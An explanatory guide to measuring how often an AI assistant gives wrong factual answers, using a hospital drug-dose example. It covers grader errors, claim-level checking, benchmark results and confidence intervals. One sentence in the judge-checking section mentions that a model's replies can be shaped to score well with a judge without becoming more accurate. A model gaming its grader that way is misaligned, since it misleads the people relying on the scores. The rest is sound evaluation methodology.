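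Lee and colleagues argue that a judge's role is to follow the reference, even though a judge that overrules a wrong reference may produce the right mark. Following the reference is the safer rule for a hospital that keeps its references up to date, because the reference can include a change made after the judge was trained. If a limit stood at 40 mg for twenty years and changed last month, the judge will treat the old limit as a stable fact, and judges were most likely to ignore the reference on stable facts.

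To check for this, the team can write two replies for each limit that changed in the past year, one with the old figure and one with the new, and see whether the judge marks both according to the updated reference.

### How grading errors can reverse a choice

Teams also use a grader's marks to make choices, such as which measure of confidence to trust. A hospital that withholds answers below 80% confidence could use the assistant's stated confidence or an adjusted version of it. Teams usually choose by comparing *Brier scores*. Each answer counts as 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and the Brier score is the average squared gap between that number and the confidence, so lower is better.

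Suppose the assistant gives ten answers with 95% confidence each, and nine are right. An adjusted rule assigns 60% to all ten. The grader wrongly rejects four of the nine right answers:

| Marks used | Brier score, stated 95% | Brier score, adjusted 60% | Better rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True: 9 right, 1 wrong | 0.0925 | 0.18 | Stated confidence |
| Grader's: 5 right, 5 wrong | 0.4525 | 0.26 | Adjusted |

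The grader's errors reverse the choice. With the adjusted rule, the hospital would withhold all ten answers, including the nine right ones.

Feng and colleagues give an exact formula for the shift. For two rules a and b,

Δₛ − Δ_Y = −2 × Σ wᵢ (pₐᵢ − p_bᵢ)(sᵢ − Yᵢ)

Here Δ is rule a's Brier score minus rule b's, using the grader's scores (Δₛ) or the true labels (Δ_Y). For answer i, pₐᵢ and p_bᵢ are the confidences under the two rules, sᵢ is the grader's score, Yᵢ is the true label, and wᵢ is the answer's weight (one tenth each in the example). The formula comes from expanding the squares, since the terms without a confidence in them are the same for both rules and cancel. In words:

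shift in the comparison = −2 × average of (difference in confidence × grading error)

In the example, a is the adjusted rule. Each of the four grading errors contributes (0.60 − 0.95) × (0 − 1) = 0.35, so the shift is −2 × 4 × 0.35 ÷ 10 = −0.28. The true difference is 0.0875, which favours the stated confidence. The grading errors change it to −0.1925, which favours the adjusted rule.

A grading error doesn't affect the choice between two confidence rules if both give that answer the same confidence. When a grader is too strict and marks a correct answer wrong, the error favours whichever rule is less confident in the answer. If one rule is less confident throughout, these errors all favour it and add up, so a grader's average error doesn't show whether it will lead to the wrong choice.

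Exact match reversed a result in the pilot. It wrongly rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. The rules selected using exact-match marks beat the models' stated confidence by 0.239 Brier points when scored on those marks, but were 0.103 points worse when scored on human marks. At a threshold of 80%, these rules let through 57 fewer correct answers per 100 and stopped only 8 more wrong ones.

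Beyond the pilot, the evidence is weaker. On 144 answers to new questions, the difference was 0.017, which could be due to chance. LLM judges led to the right rule on the pilot answers as a whole. On the new questions, the three judges given only the references led to a worse rule, but the loss was again 0.017. On the 998 EVOUNA answers, only exact match and word overlap led to a clearly worse rule. FactForm and most other graders led to a rule 0.002 below the best. This problem is probably much less of a risk for a team that uses a good LLM judge than for one that relies on exact match.

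### Steadying and checking the judge

For FACTS Parametric, the closed-book part of the FACTS tests, Cheng and colleagues gave the grader a fourth mark, "unknown", for when it can't determine whether the reply agrees with the reference. They report that this made the grader more accurate, but give no figures. Gemini 2.5 Pro marks each reply three times, and the score is the average. The researchers also tried a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Grok 4, with one mark from each. The panel ranked the tested models in the same order, so they kept the single judge, which was simpler to maintain.

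If every judge on the panel rejects the same tenth of correct answers, the ranking of the models can stay the same while every model's measured error rate is too high. An unchanged ranking is enough for a leaderboard, but a hospital needs an accurate error rate.

Repeated marking has a similar limit. Averaging three independent marks reduces the random variation to about 58% of its original size (1 ÷ √3), but doesn't reduce errors that the judge makes every time. In Feng and colleagues' study, two runs of the same LLM judge differed by only about 0.02 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, while the judges' strict errors were between 0.16 and 0.20. Repeating the marking would therefore have left most of the error in place.

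An "unknown" mark is useful if someone follows it up. Feng and colleagues examined four earlier graders and found that 79–89% of the replies marked "cannot judge" were correct, and that a second run often gave the same reply a different mark. A team that counts these replies as failures will understate the assistant's accuracy, so a pharmacist should mark them instead.

The team also has to choose a judge, preferably by testing how well each candidate agrees with people on replies from the hospital's own assistant, because good results on one task may not carry over to another. Cheng and colleagues tested a grader that looks for contradictions between a list of facts and a reply to a question about an image. People agreed with only 63% of the contradictions it reported. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, had models write legal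 judgments for a Polish qualifying exam, and LLM judges often disagreed with the official examiners. Both tasks are harder to grade than a short answer. The team also needs to recheck the judge for each new version of the assistant, because developers can, deliberately or not, shape a model's replies to score better with a judge without making them more accurate.

Feng and colleagues' sampling method saves a lot of work. People marked all 167 answers on which FactForm disagreed with at least one of the three LLM judges, but only 233 of the other 831. Each of those 233 counted as about 3.6 answers in the results. The hospital could run two or three judges on its 1,000 replies and have pharmacists look up the answers in the same way, without seeing the references.

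Lenient errors are harder to measure because a good assistant makes few mistakes. If 60 of 900 attempted answers are wrong, a random sample of 200 will contain only about 13 wrong ones. The pharmacists can instead write 100 wrong replies themselves, such as an old limit, a dose in the wrong unit or an adult dose for a child, and count how many each judge accepts. The assistant's real mistakes may be subtler than these, so a judge that catches all 100 could still miss some real ones.

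## Checking long answers claim by claim

When a nurse asks an AI assistant what she should know before giving a drug, it replies with several sentences, and no pharmacist can write a reference answer that covers everything it might mention. Test builders therefore break a long answer into *claims* (single checkable statements) and look for evidence for or against each one.

In the invented drug example, the regulator has cut the daily limit from 40 mg to 20 mg, and to 10 mg for patients with weak kidneys. The assistant answers: "The drug lowers blood pressure. Patients take it by mouth, once a day, up to 40 mg. With weak kidneys, the limit is half that. No study has found an interaction with blood thinners."

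The usual procedure has five steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims. The second sentence contains three of them.
2. The model restores missing context. "The limit is half that" means nothing on its own, so it becomes "For patients with weak kidneys, the drug's daily limit is 20 mg."
3. A program searches the web or a fixed collection of documents for evidence on each claim.
4. An LLM judge reads the evidence and decides whether it supports the claim.
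5. A formula combines the verdicts into a score.

With perfect evidence, the verdicts would be:

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The drug lowers blood pressure | True |
| Patients take it by mouth | True |
| They take it once a day | True |
| The daily limit is 40 mg | False |
| With weak kidneys, the limit is 20 mg | False |
| No study has found an interaction with blood thinners | True, because nobody has run one |

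### Precision, and how padding raises it

The simplest score is *precision*:

precision = supported claims ÷ all claims

In this example, the score is 4 ÷ 6, or 67%. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) established this scoring method by checking biographies against Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 58% at the time.

Precision ignores whatever an answer leaves out. If the drug is dangerous in pregnancy and the assistant doesn't mention it, the score is still 67%. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), from Google DeepMind, tried to fix this for LongFact, its collection of questions that call for long answers. It added a measure of recall and combined the two:

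P = S ÷ (S + N)

R = S ÷ K, but never more than 1

F1@K = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

S is the number of supported claims, N the number of unsupported ones, and K the number of supported claims that a reader is assumed to want. An answer with no supported claims scores 0. With K set to 10, three possible answers to the nurse compare like this:

| Answer | Supported | Unsupported | Precision | F1@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
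| The original | 4 | 2 | 67% | 50% |
| The original plus six trivial truths | 10 | 2 | 83% | 91% |
| Only the two correct limits | 2 | 0 | 100% | 33% |

The padded answer scores much higher on F1@10, even though it still contains both dangerous doses. Its extra claims could be that the drug comes in tablets and that doctors prescribe it. The recall term counts true claims whether or not the nurse needed them, so it penalises brevity more than a serious omission.

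A better remedy is a short list of facts that any acceptable answer must include. KnowMT-Bench, a 2025 test built on conversations, checks for such facts. For each question where an omission might hurt someone, a pharmacist could list three or four required facts, such as the warning about pregnancy. This brings back part of the work of writing reference answers, but only for those questions.

### Claims that change when they stand alone

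The second step can change the score, even though the nurse reads the same sentence and will give the same overdose either way. If the splitting model rewrites "half that" as "half the usual limit", the claim is true, because 10 mg is half of 20 mg, and precision rises to 83%. If it writes "20 mg", the claim is false.

Checking claims in isolation causes worse problems with computer code. In *HalluHard*, a test of long answers in conversation, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) found that a function defined in the answer looked invented when they sent it to a search engine on its own, so they stopped splitting code into claims and had the judge read each whole answer.

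Huang and colleagues don't split sentences in DeepFact either. Their checker judges each sentence in the context of the whole report and fails it if any part is unsupported. The assistant's answer scores 50% under that rule because its second and third sentences fail. The same four sentences can therefore score 50%, 67% or 83%, depending on how the tester splits them. Comparing precision figures from tests that split answers differently is close to meaningless.

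Splitting the answer into claims doesn't help with the last sentence, however it is done. The sentence is true, because no study has found an interaction, but a nurse will take it to mean that somebody looked for one. Two true claims can also mislead together. Huang and colleagues studied real failures of AI-written research reports and found that one type of error was merging separate facts into a misleading statement. A judge that checks each fact alone would pass them all. To catch these cases, the hospital needs a final check where a judge, or preferably a pharmacist, reads the whole answer and assesses what a nurse would do after reading it.

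### Poor evidence

The DeepMind paper also introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which many later tests adopted. For each claim, a model writes a Google query, reads the snippets that come back, and uses them to write the next query. After five searches it decides whether the results support the claim.

SAFE agreed with crowd workers on 72% of some 16,000 claims that they had already marked. The researchers then reviewed 100 of the disagreements and found SAFE right in 76. If that sample was typical, SAFE was wrong on about 7% of the claims and the crowd workers on about 21%, not counting claims that both got wrong. SAFE also cost less than a twentieth as much as the crowd workers.

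The crowd workers were a weak baseline, though. They weren't specialists, and their labels came from FActScore, which used Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the whole web. SAFE's own developers also decided who was right. The result supports little more than using SAFE in place of crowd workers on well-documented topics.

Fan and colleagues object that a snippet is only a few lines of a page. SAFE may reject a true claim if the supporting passage is in a table or a footnote, and it may accept a false one if the snippet is ambiguous. A snippet is likely to leave out a dose limit for patients with weak kidneys, because such limits often appear in a table deep inside a PDF.

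Huang and colleagues tested SAFE on 621 claims from research reports, and it was right on 55.9% of them. It accepted only 41% of the claims whose stored label was "supported", because it tends to mark a claim as unsupported when its searches find nothing. A program that accepted every claim would have been right more often, since about 59% of the claims were supported.

Their own checker works harder for its evidence:

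1. It reads the whole report to find the context of the claim.
2. It writes several different search queries.
3. It retrieves full documents and summarises them.
4. It asks follow-up questions about each document, to recover details that the summary dropped.
5. It gives a verdict with reasons, or returns to the second step if the evidence is too thin and the budget allows.

When both used GPT-4.1, this checker judged 83.4% of the claims correctly, 27.5 percentage points more than SAFE. It accepted 88% of the supported claims.

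Some of that gain may be an artefact, because versions of this checker had helped to revise the stored labels. It agreed with 84.6% of the labels in SciFact and 82.0% in Factcheck-Bench, two datasets that other researchers had labelled. Huang and colleagues raise these figures to 94.7% and 93.0% after reviewing the disagreements, but a review limited to disagreements can only raise them. Even the lower figures suggest that reading whole documents is a large improvement.

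It also costs $1.16 per claim. If the hospital's 1,000 test answers contain six claims each, one full check costs nearly $7,000. Checking related claims in groups of ten reduces the cost to about $1,260 but lowers accuracy to 76.3%.

### A real source, a supporting source and a true claim

Citations make checking easier, since they tell the judge where to look. They also make it easy to mistake one kind of success for another. Here are three answers about the invented drug's limit, which is now 20 mg:

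| Claim and citation | Source exists | Source supports the claim | Claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| "20 mg", citing a safety notice that nobody issued | No | No | Yes |
| "20 mg", citing the hospital's outdated guide | Yes | No | Yes |
| "40 mg", citing the hospital's outdated guide | Yes | Yes | No |

HalluHard tests the first two properties. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, medical guidelines and research, and 200 on programming. Another language model writes two follow-up questions in the role of the user, so each conversation has three turns. Every question outside programming comes with an instruction to cite sources in the text.

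The judge, built on a small OpenAI model, takes five claims at random from each answer with citations. It searches up to five times, opens web pages and PDFs, and picks out the most relevant passages. It records a reference error if the citation is wrong and a content error if the source doesn't fully support the claim. HalluHard counts either error as a hallucination. For programming, the judge flags the whole answer if the code installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist.

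One error the judge caught was the claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The citation was to the right paper, but the paper's rules exclude answers that change over time.

These are the hallucination rates of two leading models from late 2025, in per cent:

| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 |
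| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) with search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 |

Search helped enormously with research and medicine. It didn't help GPT-5.2 with legal cases or Claude with programming.

On the research questions, search cut Claude's reference errors from 38.6% of claims to 7.0%, and its content errors from 83.9% to 29.5%. With search, almost every claim with a reference error also had a content error, since only 29.6% of claims had an error of either kind. So in roughly 23% of its claims, Claude cited a source correctly but misreported its content. That is about a quarter of the claims with a correct citation, compared with about half for GPT-5.2 with search.

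A team that only checks whether the links work would miss all of those errors. Fan and colleagues suggest that paper titles appear all over the web while the details appear only in the full text, and that the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found. If they are right, better tools should reduce content errors, and newer models may already make fewer of them.

HalluHard's instructions to the judge are strict, so a rate of 30% doesn't mean that 30% of Claude's statements were false. In the legal version, even a wrong year in a citation to a real case is a reference error, and a claim that its source mostly but not fully supports is a content error. HalluHard would count the first two rows of the dose table as hallucinations, although the nurse would read the right limit in both.

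HalluHard would pass the third row, which is the dangerous one. Its medical questions come from guidelines published before 2023, so an answer can score well by accurately citing advice that has since changed. Huang and colleagues object more generally that a cited source may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked, and that checking citations misses claims that have none. HalluHard's claim extractor does skip uncited claims, so a false statement without a citation doesn't lower the model's score.

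HalluHard also does not measure omissions, so a model that says little can still score well. Fan and colleagues argue that sampling the same number of claims from each answer keeps models comparable, even if some write less than others. This stops long answers from dominating the average, but it does not correct for omissions, because five random claims from a cautious, uninformative answer have the same expected precision as the whole answer.

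The judge has had only a small trial. Two postgraduates spent around ten hours marking some 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. They agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content verdicts, and the judge matched their consensus on 87.9%. SAFE matched it on 81.8%, or about seven fewer claims. This is weak evidence that the new judge is better than SAFE, and the trial didn't cover law or medicine.

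Hallucination rates also rose over the three turns in the fields with citations. Fan and colleagues think the models were building on their own earlier mistakes. They found that 4% to 20% of the wrong references from the first turn came back later, depending on the model. For six of the seven models the share was 12.5% or less, so repeated references probably explain only part of the rise. The follow-up questions may also have been harder, since the instructions asked for specific ones. Whatever the cause, a hospital that tests only opening questions will miss the rise, even though a nurse who has been told 40 mg might go on to ask how to divide the dose.

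### When one false claim fails the whole answer

An average over claims can hide how often a reader meets an error. If each claim has a 1% chance of being false, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false claim in an answer with n claims is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

That is about 4% for four claims, 18% for twenty and 63% for a hundred. A nurse acts on the answer as a whole, so the hospital should report both rates.

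FACTS Grounding, Google DeepMind's test of answers about a supplied document, scores each answer as a whole. LLM judges first disqualify answers that don't address the user's request, because a model could otherwise avoid unsupported claims by saying almost nothing. They then fail any answer that contains a claim the document doesn't support. Google DeepMind averages the verdicts of judges from different developers, in case a judge favours its own company's model.

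GPT-5 scores 69.6% on this test, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*. The score counts whole answers, so it looks low beside the precision figures of other tests, which count individual claims. If answers had ten claims each and errors were independent, a model with about 96% of its claims grounded would score 69.6%. Some answers also fail at the first stage for reasons unrelated to invented facts.

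Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, a test of legal work, has a similar rule that one material hallucination voids otherwise complete work. A client would judge a brief the same way, since one invented case can make it unusable even if the other nineteen precedents are real. The rule covers only material errors, so the grader can overlook a slip that changes nothing. For the hospital, a wrong dose would be material, but a wrong year of approval usually wouldn't.

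All-or-nothing scoring magnifies the grader's mistakes. If a grader wrongly rejects 2% of true claims, a flawless answer with twenty claims has a one-in-three chance of failing. A team that uses this rule should have a person check the rejected claims in each failed answer, which is quick because there are usually only one or two.

### What developers check before release

Developers now run claim checks on prompts that resemble real use. Older tests such as LongFact have become too easy. Fan and colleagues note that the GPT-5 models get only about 1% of claims wrong on LongFact, even without web access, because its topics are so well documented.

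For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI used a grading model with web access to look for factual errors in answers to prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations. People independently assessed claims that the grader had extracted and agreed with it on 75% of them. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did. The SAFE study reached a similar conclusion, and the same reservation applies here because the company that built the grader also settled the disputes.

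The news site Aigazine gives results from the later GPT-5.2 card, which used the same general approach:

| Model | Claims that were wrong | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

For GPT-5.2, the figure in the second column is about seven times the figure in the first, even though the second column leaves out minor errors. Progress wasn't steady, since GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on both measures.

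If a grader wrongly rejected one true claim in 200, those errors alone would account for more than half of GPT-5.2's 0.8%. A quarter of the verdicts on the GPT-5 claims were in dispute. The ranking of the three models is more trustworthy than the percentages, because the same kind of grading error probably affects them all.

Fan and colleagues found a hallucination rate of 38.2% for GPT-5.2 with search on HalluHard, while OpenAI reported 0.8%. Neither figure is wrong. HalluHard covers difficult subjects and counts a claim as failed if its citation is faulty, while most ChatGPT conversations are about easier subjects. A hospital's questions probably fall between the two in difficulty, so neither figure can replace a test on the hospital's own questions.

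A long answer can also go wrong by accepting a false assumption in the question. If a nurse asks how to split a 40 mg dose when the limit is 20 mg, every claim about splitting tablets could be accurate and the answer would still be dangerous. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that this model rejected false premises 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

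On ECLeKTic, a multilingual test of factual knowledge, Mythos Preview answered 12.1% of the questions wrong and said it was unsure on 55.2%. If the remaining 32.7% were right, 27% of the answers it gave were wrong.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. The warning is about alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but it also applies to factual checks. Few ChatGPT conversations are about the dose of a new drug for a newborn, so finding no errors in a sample of them wouldn't show that the model is reliable on that question.

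### Can a model verify a fact that it can't recall?

Searching for every claim is slow and expensive, so a team may be tempted to ask a model whether each claim is true without giving it any documents. This may be useful even when the model can't produce the fact itself. People often recognise a name that they couldn't have produced, and language models show a similar pattern.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight small open models on 150 invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The models learned to verify these facts before they learned to state them. When training moved on to unrelated material, their ability to state the facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly.

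The researchers then tried commercial models on real facts, ranging from stock-market prices, which get heavy coverage, to winning lottery numbers, which get very little. Basketball scores fall in between. Asked for the scores of games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 was right half the time. Shown a correct score, it accepted it 80% of the time, and it rejected 88% of the incorrect ones. Put a right and a wrong score to it separately and, if the two verdicts are independent, the outcomes are:

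| GPT-5.4's verdicts | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts only the right score | 0.80 × 0.88 | 70.4% |
| Accepts only the wrong score | 0.20 × 0.12 | 2.4% |
| Accepts both | 0.80 × 0.12 | 9.6% |
| Rejects both | 0.20 × 0.88 | 17.6% |

A model can be useful for checking facts that it often fails to recall. Its usefulness depends on how plausible the wrong answers are, since "The capital of France is Banana" is easier to reject than "The capital of France is London". Kumar and colleagues found that judges looking for unsupported statements in a text did little better than chance without the source document. A model that checks basketball scores well may not check drug interactions well.

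This check is also weakest when facts have changed, which is when the hospital most needs it. Davidson and colleagues changed the answers to some of the invented facts and continued training the models. When asked directly, the models gave the new answer, but when asked to verify an answer, they accepted both the new one and the old one. This is probably because the new training text didn't include any statement that the old answer was wrong. News of a dose change often has the same omission. For example, a page may give the limit as 20 mg without mentioning that it used to be 40 mg.

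The commercial models showed a milder form of this. Davidson and colleagues asked the models whether a song had held a certain place in the American singles chart in a given week. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models were better at rejecting a random song from the top ten than one that had held the place a week earlier or later.

More reasoning made OpenAI's models more willing to accept both correct and incorrect statements, so it didn't solve the problem. Adding a second model from another developer helps less than one might hope. On questions about old share prices, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were each right over 90% of the time, but they failed on the same questions more than twice as often as expected by chance.

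The hospital could still use a checker without documents as a simple first step before a full search. The team can ask a model in separate prompts whether the limit is 40 mg and whether it is 20 mg. If the model answers yes to both, the limit may have changed, and a pharmacist should look it up.

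## Estimating the true error rate

The hospital's grader marked 60 of the assistant's 900 attempted answers wrong, an error rate of 6.7%. Another 900 questions of the same kind would have given a slightly different figure, perhaps 5.9% or 7.4%. The team wants to know how often the assistant will be wrong on the questions staff ask next month, and 6.7% is only an estimate of that.

### The margin around 6.7%

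*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of questions. This population is hypothetical for most public tests, but the hospital's test comes close to having a real one, provided the team drew its questions at random from those staff ask.

The standard error measures how far the test result typically lands from the true rate through the luck of the draw. For an error rate p on n independent questions, it is

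√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With a measured error rate of 6.7% on 900 questions, the standard error is 0.83 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, from about 5.0% to 8.3%. If the team repeated the test many times with new questions, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate. The interval accounts only for chance variation, so a faulty reference answer or an overly strict grader can shift the result without widening the interval.

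In 2026, NIST published guidance on this, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues). It separates benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy, according to Executive Gov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*. For the hospital, this is the difference between how the assistant does on these 1,000 questions and how it would do on all the questions they stand for. The guidance uses generalized linear mixed models. A simple one gives each AI system an ability and each question a difficulty, and calculates the chance of a right answer from the two. The difficulty estimates can also help a team find questions worth rechecking. A separate NIST draft covers the whole evaluation process, from choosing a test to reporting the results. NIST announced it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*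 and took comments until 31 March 2026.

The simple formula works badly on small groups of questions. If the assistant got two of 50 questions on children's doses wrong, the formula would give an interval from −1.4% to 9.4%. An error rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval avoids this. With k wrong answers and z = 1.96, it is

(k + z²/2) ÷ (n + z²) ± z ÷ (n + z²) × √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)

which gives 1.1% to 13.5% for the children's doses. For all 900 answers it gives 5.2% to 8.5%, hardly different from the simple formula.

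Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested such formulas on simulated results with a known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the simple 95% interval contained the truth only 92.5% of the time, averaged over accuracies from 0 to 100%. It did worse near 0% and near 100%, and a good assistant's accuracy would be near 100%. If the true error rate is 2%, there is a 13% chance of seeing no errors in 100 questions. The simple interval then shrinks to exactly 0% and misses the true rate. Bowyer and his co-authors recommend Wilson intervals or a Bayesian alternative, both of which performed well on small samples.

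### Related questions and repeated runs

The formula assumes that every question is a separate piece of evidence. But if the assistant has learned the wrong limit for a drug, it may get all five questions about that drug wrong. Miller adjusts for such clusters by adding up how far the results within each one move together. For clusters of equal size m, the adjustment multiplies the standard error by roughly

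√(1 + (m − 1) × r)

where r is the correlation between results in the same cluster, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). Suppose the 900 questions cover 180 drugs, with five questions each and r = 0.3. The interval widens to 4.2–9.1%, as wide as it would be with only about 410 independent questions.

The adjustment can be much larger than that. Miller found that it tripled the standard error of Anthropic models' scores on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but added only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

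Asking each question several times helps less than a team might expect. With K runs per question, Miller splits the variance (the square of the standard error) into two parts:

(variance between questions + variance within a question ÷ K) ÷ n

More runs shrink only the second part. Suppose the assistant is wrong two times out of three on a tenth of the questions and never wrong on the rest, which also averages 6.7%. The results for the hospital would be:

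| What the team does | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Asks 900 independent questions once | 5.0–8.3% |
| Asks each of them ten times and averages per question | 5.3–8.0% |
| Asks each ten times and counts 9,000 independent answers | 6.2–7.2% |

The last interval is wrong, because asking about the same drug ten times tells the team nothing about other drugs.

Jackson and colleagues ran each model on AA-Omniscience only once. They justified this with ten repeated runs of a few models, in which the net scores barely changed. This shows that random variation between runs is small, but it doesn't measure how much the scores depend on the choice of questions. With 6,000 independent questions, Claude 4.1 Opus's winning net score of 4.8 would still have an interval of about 2.7 to 6.9.

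Miller also warns against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how much its answers vary, just to get steadier results. The hospital would then be testing an assistant that behaves differently from the one on the wards. The estimate might not be any more precise either, since the model could go from being right 60% of the time to always right on one question, and from being right 40% of the time to always wrong on another.

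When the supplier offers a new version, the team should compare the two versions question by question. Suppose both answer the same 900 questions, and errors fall from 60 to 45 because the new version fixes 30 old errors and makes 15 new ones. If the team treats the results as two separate tests, the interval for the 1.7-point improvement is −0.5 to 3.8, so the improvement could be luck. If the team pairs the results by question, the interval is 0.2 to 3.1. In an example with plausible but invented figures, Miller calculates that a test needs about 1,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. Detecting a smaller difference takes far more questions.

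### What a clean result proves

Suppose the assistant answers 300 questions about maximum doses and gets none wrong. Its true error rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent questions is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%. Taking logarithms, n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

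p ≈ 3 ÷ n

So 300 answers without an error support the claim that the error rate is below 1%, and 3,000 support a claim of below 0.1%. To show an error rate below 1 in 10,000, the team would need 30,000 answers without an error. If staff ask 2,000 dose questions a week, an error rate just under 1% still means almost 20 wrong doses a week.

A single error changes the limit to about 4.7 ÷ n, so the team would need around 475 questions to support "below 1%".

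The rule is easy to misuse. If the 300 questions cover only 30 drugs, and the assistant gets each drug either entirely right or entirely wrong, the team has only 30 independent pieces of evidence and a limit of about 10%. If the grader misses a tenth of wrong answers, the limit for 300 independent questions rises to 3 ÷ (0.9 × 300), or 1.1%. The rule doesn't apply if the team found errors, rewrote the assistant's instructions, and reran the same 300 questions until every answer was correct.

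### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Some of the hospital's 60 "errors" may be right answers that the grader rejected. To correct for this, the team needs two figures. *Sensitivity* is the share of wrong answers that the grader flags, and *specificity* is the share of correct answers that it passes. The flagged answers are a mixture of real and false alarms:

flagged share = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

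Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the grader flags 90% of wrong answers and passes 98% of correct ones, the hospital's corrected error rate is (0.067 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.98 − 1), or 5.3%. That means about 48 of the 900 answers are wrong. The grader flagged 43 of those, along with 17 correct answers.

The statisticians Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges. (They measure accuracy instead of error, so their "sensitivity" is the specificity used here.) They also show how to include the uncertainty in the two figures. Suppose pharmacists measured the 90% on 100 wrong answers and the 98% on 200 correct ones. Leaving out a small adjustment that Lee and colleagues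 make for small samples, the interval around 5.3% depends on what it includes:

| Sources of uncertainty included | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| The 900 test questions only | 3.5–7.2% |
| Also the 300 answers used to check the grader | 2.5–8.1% |

Nearly all of the extra width comes from uncertainty about the grader's specificity. Most answers are correct, so if the grader's true pass rate for correct answers is 97% rather than 98%, it raises about nine more false alarms. A similar drop in sensitivity affects less than one answer. Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing the checking between correct and wrong answers, which for the hospital works out to about six correct answers for every wrong one.

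The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, measures how well the grader distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones. It is 0.88 here and would be 0 for a grader that marks at random. Dividing by a small number magnifies every other error, so the corrected estimate is unreliable when the grader is poor.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows what happens when a team measures the grader on one model's answers and uses the figures for another's. He compared two small open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge:

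| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's marks, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with one set of figures for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with separate figures for each | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The shared correction made a wrong estimate much worse, and its interval misses the true value by a wide margin. This is an extreme case because the judge hardly distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (the formula's denominator was 0.09).

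A good grader can still mislead the hospital in the same way. Suppose a new version of the assistant lowers the true error rate from 5.3% to 4%, but writes longer replies, so the grader passes only 96% of its correct answers. The grader then flags 7.4% of all answers, and correcting that with the old figures gives an estimated error rate of 6.2%, so the team would reject a better assistant. Fiedler recommends measuring the grader separately on each model at first, and reporting sensitivity and specificity with their own intervals.

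### A legal test where the judge was too strict

Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, built a test from questions that people had put to South Korea's fire agency about safety regulations. GPT-4o answered the questions and also judged the answers against the agency's official replies. Two of the researchers then marked answers by hand, with the official replies and the relevant laws in front of them. In per cent of all answers:

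| | People: correct | People: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2 | 0.9 | 62.1 |
| Judge: wrong | 10.8 | 27.1 | 37.9 |
| Total | 72.0 | 28.0 | 100 |

The judge agreed with people on 88.3% of answers, which Chae and colleagues call high. But in nearly all the disagreements, the judge marked an answer wrong that people had marked correct, so it put the error rate at 37.9%, while people put it at 28.0%. It often rejected answers that were more detailed than the official reply.

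The table implies a sensitivity of 27.1 ÷ 28.0, or 96.8%, and a specificity of 61.2 ÷ 72.0, or 85.0%. Putting these into the formula with 37.9% gives back 28.0%, as it must, since all the figures come from the same answers. The correction is only useful on answers that nobody marked by hand. Applied to other results in the paper, it gives these accuracies, in per cent:

| Answers | Judge | Corrected |
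|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with documents found by search | 44.0 | 49.9 |
| GPT-4o with all the relevant documents | 59.0 | 68.2 |
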